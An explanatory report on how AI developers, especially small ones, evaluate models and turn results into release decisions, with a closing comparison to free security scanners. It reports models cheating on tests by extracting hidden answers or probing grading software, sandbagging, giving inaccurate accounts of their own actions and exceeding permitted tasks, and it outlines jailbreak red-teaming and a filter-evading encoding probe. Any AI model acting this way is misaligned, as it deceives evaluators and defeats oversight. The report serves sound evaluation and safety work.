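GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, with the same scaffold. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points in a rerun. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, and the older one in 29%. The newer model tended to start long jobs, such as training runs or password cracking, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

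Transluce makes Docent, the transcript tool it used, so it had a reason to show a quick success with it. Leaving out the timed-out tasks may also favour one model, since the remaining tasks are probably shorter. But the finding is plausible, and a set-up that held back a new model in this way would also make the model look safer than it was.

### Graders that get it wrong

Language models that grade answers make mistakes. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and other organisations, lists the common ones. Graders sometimes start doing the task instead of marking it, or report content that is not in the text. They can also favour long answers, and answers written by themselves or by similar models. Because of that last bias, Inspect's default of having the tested model grade itself is a poor choice.

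Small error rates can badly distort a score when the behaviour is rare. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *m* the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and *w* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported share is then:

*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reported rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless. With a different model, grader error could make the reported rate too low. If 30% of the answers are harmful, and the grader misses a third of those and wrongly flags none of the rest, the reported rate is 20%.

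A developer that knows *m* and *w* can work backwards:

*p* = (*r* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *w*)

To learn them, someone has to mark a sample of answers by hand. In the first example, a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate *m*. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling from every category the grader assigned, including the answers it did not flag. The developer must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sample, which a beginner could easily forget to do.

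### Models that cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% success time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the secret tests.

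METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

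METR called none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A developer without specialists would have had the figures but struggled to make that argument. One weakness of METR's conclusion is that its agreement with OpenAI gave the company the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

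The problem affects more than one model. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and analysed the hacking evaluations in detail. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise or probing the testing software for the answer. AISI uses "cheating" without implying that a model intends to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with ability, and AISI suspects that it depends a lot on how developers train their models.

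Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, though an inexperienced tester might try it. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. AISI instead uses a language model to check each run and has people review transcripts before it publishes a result. It still treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum.

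Cheating doesn't always change the score much. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's past test logs and found that cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of successes on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and similarly small shares on SWE-bench Verified. On an internal test that asks models to exploit known software flaws, the share was at least 4.8%, because some models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of using the flaw. A small developer with a modest model could reasonably hope for rates closer to these than to GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a few cheating attempts can matter a lot if they occur on the hardest tasks, since those determine how dangerous the model appears.

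### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. It might refuse more often, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The clues can be trivial. Dubois and colleagues describe how error messages in AgentHarm, a public test of harmful behaviour by agents, showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

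METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and misbehave openly. This partly reassured METR, because misbehaviour that was easy to see suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A non-specialist would probably take the drop in misbehaviour as good news.

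No free tool settles this question. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect test awareness as an open problem. A developer can at least remove obvious clues that the model is being tested from file names and prompts, then check whether it behaves differently in the test than in ordinary use.

### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

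Most of these faults can be found only by looking at what the model did. In a 2025 case study, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Even if they averaged only 5,000, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 2,000 hours to read them all.

The researchers first read failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. Then, across all the transcripts, they counted messages and tool use and measured the length of the models' comments. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had a language model label a subset of the messages.

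The pass rates had looked sensible, with newer models solving more tasks and the newest from each of two developers solving 55%. But a plot of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of another model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model was typing its refusals into the box for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

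AISI called this a serious fault in its results, because it could not tell whether the model could do the tasks the model had never tried. An attacker who got past the refusals might have found the model much more capable than its pass rate suggested. For an open-weight model, whose refusals anyone can remove, the score would have been almost useless as evidence of safety.

Other models gave up more quietly, by announcing that a task was impossible, asking the user for help or writing long farewells. Some reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. A pass rate would have counted all of this as ordinary failure.

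The researchers found the biggest fault with simple methods. A simple program can chart transcript lengths or count apologies, and a developer without safety staff could have investigated from there. But the researchers had to notice that the chart looked strange and work out what it meant for their claims about the model.

### Inspect Scout's seven steps

Inspect Scout is a free program for this kind of work, which AISI built with Meridian Labs on top of Inspect. It runs "scanners", automatic checks that look for a given pattern across thousands of transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps for using it, and Dubois and colleagues work through them with an example:

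1. Decide on the purpose. Some models had done worse than expected at hacking puzzles, and the team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. Organise the transcripts. The team put 1,247 of them in a database, leaving out incomplete runs.
3. Read some. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined to take a key step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others that used different language.
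4. Narrow the question. The team now asked how often the models refused, and in what way.
5. Build a scanner. A language model sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from an honest effort to an outright refusal. At first it sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying it, so the team rewrote its instructions.
6. Check the scanner against human judgment. A researcher labelled transcripts by hand, and in a check on 400 of them the scanner got 99.0% right. The team also noticed models abandoning tasks by claiming that they were unsolvable, and widened its definition of a refusal to include this.
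7. Use the results. The team could rerun the refused tasks or compare refusal rates between models.

The 99.0% result shows that a scanner can do very well on a clear question, but it would probably do worse on a subtler one, such as whether a model had tried to mislead its user. The team changed its definition after looking at the validation results and then reused the same set, so a fresh sample would have been a stricter test. Dubois and colleagues name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 when describing the check, so it is unclear which model did the scanning.

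### What the tools take over and what they leave

Scout removes much of the work of searching, and its ready-made scanners cover refusals, signs of test awareness and attempts to use missing tools. A developer that runs these three benefits somewhat from AISI's experience without knowing what to look for. Teams with specialists need this help too. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre could not have checked every transcript by hand, so it built its own AI reviewers on Inspect. Scout's users must still decide which other behaviours matter for the model and whether the scanner's labels are right.

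Transect helps reviewers examine a single long run by putting events, token use, helper agents' work and a language model's labels on one timeline, with links to the original text. The UK AI Security Institute demonstrated it on a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which agents carried out an AI research project. The timeline showed a lot of routine work and drafting of the final paper but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper might have missed that.

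To get such a timeline, users must describe the task and list the behaviours Transect should label. The institute's researchers knew that good research needs a hypothesis-forming stage, so they could spot that it was missing. A user who left that stage off the list would get an equally tidy timeline that didn't show it was missing. The institute warns that analysing transcripts with language models involves a great many choices, which makes results hard to reproduce. Transect records those choices in a reusable file, so others can at least check them.

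AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical framework that assesses how reliable a language model is as a grader while also answering the researcher's main question. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for measuring biases, such as a preference for long answers, and for combining the judgments of several graders. With it, users don't have to invent their own method for separating a grader's habits from real differences between models. But people still have to mark a sample of answers and agree on what counts as harmful. If a company's three reviewers share a misunderstanding about chemistry, the framework will use their mistake as the correct answer.

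Another AISI tool, optstop, determines how many times to repeat a test. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops testing when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise runs the whole planned test. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success can be the most important result in a safety test.

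*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind optstop, reports trials with 200 questions repeated ten times, or 2,000 planned runs. Across nine settings, optstop reached equivalent conclusions with about 60 to 860 runs, which is 57% to 97% fewer than planned. The trials used public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, so they are weaker evidence about long hacking tasks.

This removes a calculation that many beginners get wrong. The user still chooses how precise the answer must be and has to present the tasks in random order. AISI suggests first running optstop on a finished test, or alongside a full one, to see whether the results match. But optstop measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of runs. If a grader is wrong about one answer in ten, or a third of the tasks are broken, optstop will stop early and give the wrong score.

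NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, offers guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in a document called AI 800-2. A small team can use it to learn which questions a careful tester asks, but must still answer them for its own model, which can take a lot of work. To deal with cheating, for example, Hamin and Edelman advise reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing for each benchmark what an agent may use. Anyone can write "do not search the internet for the answer" in a prompt, but finding a loophole before a model does requires someone who understands both the task and the software that scores it.

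### A careful non-specialist's attempt

Suppose that an invented company with good engineers and no safety staff has made 200 runs at a set of hacking tasks. Its engineers could do a fair amount in a few days:

1. Chart the length of the runs. Look at those that hit a time or token limit, and at successes that came suspiciously fast.
2. Run Scout's three ready-made scanners.
3. Read about 30 transcripts, including passes, failures and some that no scanner flagged.
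4. Mark a sample of the grader's decisions by hand.
5. Recalculate the score with the doubtful runs counted as failures, then as successes, then left out, as METR did.

The last step needs no knowledge of hacking. Suppose that out of 200 runs, 24 were honest successes and 20 more were cheating attempts that worked. The score is 12% if the cheating runs count as failures, 22% if they count as successes, and about 13% if they are excluded. A company that delays its release at 20% can see that the decision depends on how it treats those 20 runs, and that it should get help before going further. If all three scores fall well below 20%, the cheating probably doesn't affect the decision.

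The company would most likely make mistakes where spotting a fault takes knowledge of the subject. If a model crashes a server instead of exploiting its flaw, the grader may record a success, and an engineer who has never attacked a system could easily accept that result. Faults in the tasks themselves are even harder to spot. Three expert engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but faults remained, and OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to find them, plus another team to recheck what they flagged. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, while an AI-assisted review with a researcher's final check found 200. A small company that relied on AI review alone might miss some of what experienced people would catch.

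The company might also trust a clean scan too much. Scanners miss things, and a team that has found no refusals or cheating will feel justified in believing a low score. It would be better to first test the scanner on a few transcripts known to contain the problem, as AISI did with examples of cheating its staff had found by hand. A newcomer may not have such examples, but a public collection would be easy to share.

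How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the company is testing. The staff of a tutoring service can judge whether a chatbot's reply to a child was harmful, perhaps better than a safety specialist could, so they could check a grader's work on such replies without special training. Few of them could read 800 messages from a failed attack on a computer network and tell how close the agent came to getting in.

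## Turning a result into a decision

The invented company with the hacking tasks could score its model at 12%, 13% or 22%, depending on how it counts the cheating, and its rule is to delay a release at 20% or above. Suppose it gets help and settles on 22%, so it has to delay. Its testing framework stores the score, but people still have to decide what to do in the meantime, what result would allow the release, and who can refuse when a customer expects the model on Monday.

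### What has to be in place first

A score can change a release only if the developer has prepared four things:

- A threshold. The developer has to fix it before seeing any results, and the number needs a reason. If 20% doesn't correspond to some level of help for some kind of attacker, it is only a round figure.
- A list of responses. A company that hosts its model can add filters, restrict hacking features to customers it has vetted, watch accounts for suspicious use, or postpone the launch. An open-weight developer has a shorter list. It can hold the weights back, offer the model only through its own servers, or retrain it.
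- The means to carry out those responses. Someone has to build and test a filter, and a company that postpones a launch has to pay its staff until the launch happens.
- A person who can stop the release, even when the people selling the model object.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends setting thresholds in pairs, one number for the danger and one for the protection that must go with it. The invented company might decide that if its model solves 20% of the hacking tasks, at most one in a hundred attempts to get past its safeguards may succeed. The number for protection is harder to choose. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this choice as a key challenge, because safeguard tests can't settle whether to release a model until someone has chosen what to measure and what result is good enough.

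### One decision, from score to retest

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows a hypothetical developer through such a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The steps below come from the paper, but the company and its numbers are invented.

The company hosts an assistant that could help beginners carry out ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It will accept at most $20 million a year in added damage. Threat specialists estimate that beginners make 100 serious attempts a year and that each success costs the victim $10 million. As in the fraud example, multiplying these two figures by the average chance of success gives the expected yearly damage. Here that chance depends on how long criminals keep trying.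 Suppose half of them give up after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 20% after 26 weeks. The middle columns show the chance of success for each group:

| Situation | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | Yearly damage | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 5% | $13m | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 20% | $80m | $67m |
| Safeguards at release | 0% | 2% | 10% | $26m | $13m |
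| After a new jailbreak | 1% | 6% | 16% | $55m | $42m |
| After the fix | 0% | 3% | 11% | $31m | $18m |

1. Measure the danger without safeguards. Using the results of hacking tests, specialists estimate how far beginners would get with a version of the model that never refuses. It would add $67 million a year, so the company can't release it in that form.
2. Add safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts.
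3. Measure how much the safeguards slow people down. Threat specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get useful answers to them. The company records how long each person takes and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's answer). It doesn't actually ban the red team's accounts, because they would then have less time to look for weaknesses. It adds a time penalty instead, based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.
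4. Turn the lost time into risk. Suppose that some work takes four weeks with the unguarded model, and that evading the safeguards adds eight. A criminal who gives up after 12 weeks then gets only as far as he would have got in four, and his chance of success drops from 10% to 2%. Across all three groups, the assistant now adds $13 million a year, and the company releases it.
5. Keep attacking the safeguards after release. The red team searches the internet and black markets for new tricks, as criminals would, and finds a jailbreak. If the company left it open, the added damage would climb to $42 million a year.
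6. Respond and retest. The company blocks the trick, the red team tries again, and the new estimate is $18 million. If no fix had worked, the company would have had to restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues allow their developer one month to respond. They simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to do the work. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be much too long for a crime that takes a few days.

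The result depends heavily on the specialists' guesses. If beginners made 160 attempts a year instead of 100, the safeguards that passed at release would allow $20.8 million in added damage, and the company should not have launched. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They still think it is better than no model, but warn that very cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

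Much of the method is free. The team put an interactive version of the calculation online, and UK AISI publishes a template of questions for developers who test their safeguards. A small company could fill in the calculator in an afternoon. But it would still have to find threat specialists and a red team more skilled than the criminals, whose work determines whether the result is meaningful.

The method also covers only hosted models. It relies on the claim that nobody outside the company can remove the safeguards, which is false for downloaded weights. An open-weight developer would have to base its decision on the figure without safeguards, $67 million in this example. It would need a different argument, for instance that its model is too weak to help.

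### How practitioners use scores

Few practitioners seem to decide whether to release a model based on a public score alone. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight working on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and bad results carried more weight than good ones. One interviewee called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A scientist who builds safety tests for his company got nervous when colleagues said a model could be launched based on a benchmark. Public tests did not meet his needs because his company defined safety by its own policy.

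This suggests that a free tool is more useful to a developer without specialists when it finds a problem than when it finds none. If the tool finds that the model readily writes malware, the developer has a reason to stop, even if the tool missed other problems.

People who build safety benchmarks gave similar answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations for consequential decisions but relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One participant saw no clear consequences of a good or bad score on a public safety benchmark, except that a company could declare its product okay, and another worried about "a false sense" of safety.

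Both samples are small, and neither team watched a release decision being made. Nearly all of Hardy and colleagues' participants were men, and some were recruited through other participants. The Carnegie Mellon team recruited mainly through its own contacts, and its interviewees had worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so their views may not apply to hacking or weapons. The 2024 interviews also predate Petri and other tools that test models as agents. Still, users and builders of benchmarks agree on this point, and the builders have little reason to understate the value of their own work.

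Not every developer can use their alternatives. A company about to release its first model has no user logs, and an open-weight developer never sees what people do with downloaded copies. These developers have more reason than the interviewees' employers to rely on public tests, but less information to tell when the results are misleading.

### What the largest developers have written down

A small developer might hope to copy its thresholds and responses from the leading companies. SaferAI's researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came top with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. These were the findings on the parts that a release decision needs:

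| Part of a decision | What the 12 frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | None stated a probability together with a severity |
| Measurable threshold for danger | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Measurable threshold for safeguards | None scored above 10% |
| Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | Ten scored 50% or more |
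| Senior officer responsible for risk | Eight scored 0%, Anthropic 75% |

Most companies defined danger in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI gave one of the few numerical thresholds. For AI that improves itself, the threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Companies also often hedged their promises to stop. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

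SaferAI scored companies' published documents rather than their conduct, so a company with strict private thresholds would score badly. One of SaferAI's researchers had also helped devise the standard it used, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the AI company that came third. But a developer looking for numbers to copy can use only what companies publish, and the assessment is good evidence that they publish very few.

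Procedures are easier to borrow. Six companies scored 75% for explaining who decides on a release and on what basis, and a firm of five people could adapt those rules quickly. Makers of open-weight models offer fewer examples. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had promised to publish frameworks but had not done so when SaferAI assessed them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

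A published threshold had some effect on OpenAI's conduct in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it then paused some of its model work. The concern was the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September.

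Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI dropped a launch planned for October after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not name them in the original report, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Other results had improved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised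 actions, and Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its business skills and efficiency but gives no results for the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had done worse on. Outsiders know that OpenAI acted on a test result, but they can't check what threshold it used or by how much the new model passed it.

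A developer without specialists could copy the comparison with the previous version. It could run Petri on both models with the same settings and hold the new one back if it deceives its users more often. Practitioners told Hardy and colleagues that they already used benchmarks in much this way, and that a drop in a score could lead a team to look for another version of the model to release. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't help with a first model, and it misses any fault that both versions share.

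### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published its joint assessment with AISI. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though the simulated network had no defenders.

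K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not their safeguards.

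The assessment covers only the model's behaviour, so it can't show whether Moonshot ran similar tests, had a threshold or considered the risk acceptable. Moonshot had tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, so it was able to run free tools. The two cases also don't allow a fair comparison of the companies, because OpenAI's tests found a model exceeding its instructions, while the K3 assessment found a model following harmful ones.

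Timing is the clearer difference. OpenAI had its results before the public could use GPT-6.1, while the public results on K3 came a week after its launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. Four days was enough time to postpone the release, but hardly enough to improve the model's refusals through training and test them again. The two institutes could inform Moonshot's decision about whether to postpone, but they couldn't make it.

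### Can outside pressure replace internal judgement?

Some might argue that a developer doesn't need its own judges if test results are public, because customers, journalists and regulators will do the judging. This argument has some merit. SaferAI's researchers cite evidence that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Pressure may also have influenced OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 after a summer of publicly reported incidents.

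xAI is a counterexample. It released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on testing, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. A draft of its framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded them. The final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out. Outsiders noticed all of this, and SaferAI's researchers put it on record, but the model was already out.

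Public pressure also depends on people paying attention, and few small developers get much attention. One of the benchmark builders in the Carnegie Mellon interviews published his test online and presented it at a conference, but never really learned whether anyone used it. A little-known company that publishes a poor Petri score may get no response, and it can also choose not to publish. Public attention can give a developer a reason to act on a bad result, but someone inside the company still has to obtain that result, understand it and act before the release, especially if the release is irreversible.

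### Experts without the power to stop a release

Expertise alone is not enough either. OpenAI's framework, as SaferAI assessed it, had a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed test results and recommended next steps, but OpenAI's leadership could decide without it. A board committee could review the leadership's decisions, and the board could reverse them. If leaders ignored the group and the board did nothing, even a good evaluation would not affect the decision.

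Anthropic had gone further than the other companies in documenting who could make decisions. It had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, and staff could report breaches anonymously. It had also committed to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The older policy already had a similar exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed dangerous abilities without equivalent protection.

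This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a threshold it has set, even when it employs some of the field's best evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators may have supported the change, so it doesn't show that the company overruled them. A company can also hold back a model without a formal pledge. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 over faults in the model's behavior, without announcing that the model had crossed a published threshold.

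A five-person company usually has the reverse problem. Its founder can stop a release without persuading a committee, but may not know when to do it. The founder can make up for some of this before testing starts by writing down a threshold, promising to hold the release for a month if the model crosses it, and setting aside money for an outside opinion. The only part that takes a background in safety is choosing the threshold, such as 20% instead of 5%.

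## What free security scanners did for small software teams

Small software companies faced a similar problem long before anyone tested language models for danger. They had products to secure but no security staff, and they could download free scanners that looked for flaws automatically. Researchers have since measured what these scanners caught, what they missed and how often people acted on the results. Most of these studies cover open-source projects or developers in general, so they are indirect evidence about small companies, but they go back much further than studies of AI testing tools.

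### How a security scanner works

Take an invented company of three people that runs an online shop. They wrote the shop's own pages, but most of the code comes from free libraries that other people maintain. Three kinds of scanner could help them:

- A dependency scanner checks the libraries. It lists each one with its version number and looks it up in a public database of known flaws. If the database records a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a payment library and the shop uses 2.3, the scanner raises an alert.
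- A web scanner attacks the running site. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, divide such a scanner into three parts. A crawler follows links to find every page and form. An attack module fills in the forms with harmful input, such as a fragment of a database command. An analysis module checks the replies, and may treat a database error message as a sign that the attack worked.
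- A static analysis tool reads the company's own code without running it and flags patterns that often cause bugs.

NVIDIA's garak works most like a web scanner. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar explain in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs* that garak sends a model thousands of prompts based on hundreds of known weaknesses and checks each reply for signs of failure. One test encodes racist text and asks the model to decode it, which can get past a filter that looks only for offensive words.

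Starting any of these tools takes very little security knowledge. A user can enter the shop's address into a web scanner and wait, often for less than half an hour.

### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, a security specialist, coined the term "security poverty line" for organisations that cannot afford an effective level of security. In *security poverty line and junk food*, a 2011 post on her blog Idoneous Security, she described a rough survey of what $2,000 could buy. The options were mostly old, preventive technology such as firewalls and antivirus software, plus a scanner that would find problems "that you can't afford to fix". She did not think free software solved this, because someone has to install and maintain it, and she asked readers who at their dentist's office would know how.

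Nather also said that when one employee looks after all the computers, that person is too busy with breakdowns and new installations to maintain existing systems properly. The organisation then depends on outside companies and ends up leaving them decisions about risk that it should make itself.

*Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized British firms placed themselves below the line. Self-assessment is a rough measure, and Duo Security, which ran the survey, sells security products. Herr and colleagues argue that money or free expertise alone may not help, because the products are often badly designed and larger firms keep hiring away the best specialists. They add that a lack of skills can hold back even organisations with plenty of revenue. The same could happen to a company that has raised enough money to train a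 large model but employs nobody who can test it for safety.

### Eight flaws that no scanner found

Doupé and colleagues built a working photo-sharing site, planted 16 flaws in it and ran 11 scanners on it. Three of the scanners were free, and the most expensive cost up to $32,500. The researchers tested each scanner three times, with more human help each time. They first gave it only the address of the home page, then added a way to log in, and finally clicked through the vulnerable pages themselves so that it could follow.

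Eight of the 16 flaws were not found by any scanner, even when the scanners had the most help. The four best scanners each found six. The researchers also asked a group of students with average security skills to examine the site, and the students found 15.

The scanners missed some flaws because they could not reach them. None could upload a photo until a person had demonstrated how, so none found the flaw in the upload feature. One scanner guessed the administrator's password, "admin", but did not report it, apparently because it had not detected that the login worked.

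Other flaws were recognizable only to someone who knew what the site was for. A customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price fell to zero. The site produced no error because customers were allowed to take each step. A person would see that customers shouldn't get photos for free, but a scanner that checks for a list of general attacks would not test for this. Moonshot's team had a similar gap when it tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo's menu of tests, which covered little of the harm an agent with tools could do.

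Price made little difference, and some free or very cheap scanners did as well as ones that cost thousands of dollars. Human help mattered more. Burp, one of the cheapest, found four flaws on its own and two more after a person had guided it through the site. One scanner raised 317 false alarms in a single setting, and someone would have had to check each one. Doupé and colleagues concluded that users need a sophisticated understanding of both the site and the tool's limits.

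The experiment used one site that the researchers built, and scanners have had many years to improve since then, so its exact numbers are no guide to current tools. The coupon flaw is better evidence because it came from rules specific to that shop, and better crawling would not have exposed it.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

A scanner that finds a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had used static analysis tools. All of them thought the tools were worthwhile, but 19 complained that the results did not explain well enough what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it. Seventeen had trouble adapting the tools to their needs. The most frequent difficulty was the lack of good "quick fixes", corrections that the tool can apply automatically.

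Sixteen of the 20 participants worked at one large company, and the other four were graduate students with industry experience, so this is not a study of small teams. Small teams probably have the same trouble with fewer colleagues to ask. Drawing on one participant's experience, the paper describes a developer at a small company who installed a free tool called FindBugs and was happy with it at first. She later went back to checking code by hand, which was more work but less confusing. *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2020) reports that poor interfaces also lead developers to abandon static analysis tools for security, which leaves preventable flaws in place.

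Dependency scanners give simpler alerts, but many of them are irrelevant. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects and ran two popular free scanners, Grype and Trivy. When they checked a set of alerts by hand, 92.0% were false alarms, mainly because the project contained the faulty library but never used the faulty part of it. For example, the online shop might use a payment library only to format prices, while the flaw is in the refund code.

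The team then added a check of which functions each project calls, removing 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, eight would be real, and the check would cut the 92 false ones to about 35. Even if it kept all eight real ones, about four in five of the remaining alerts would still be false. The check is also difficult to automate, because the public databases often do not record which function contains a flaw.

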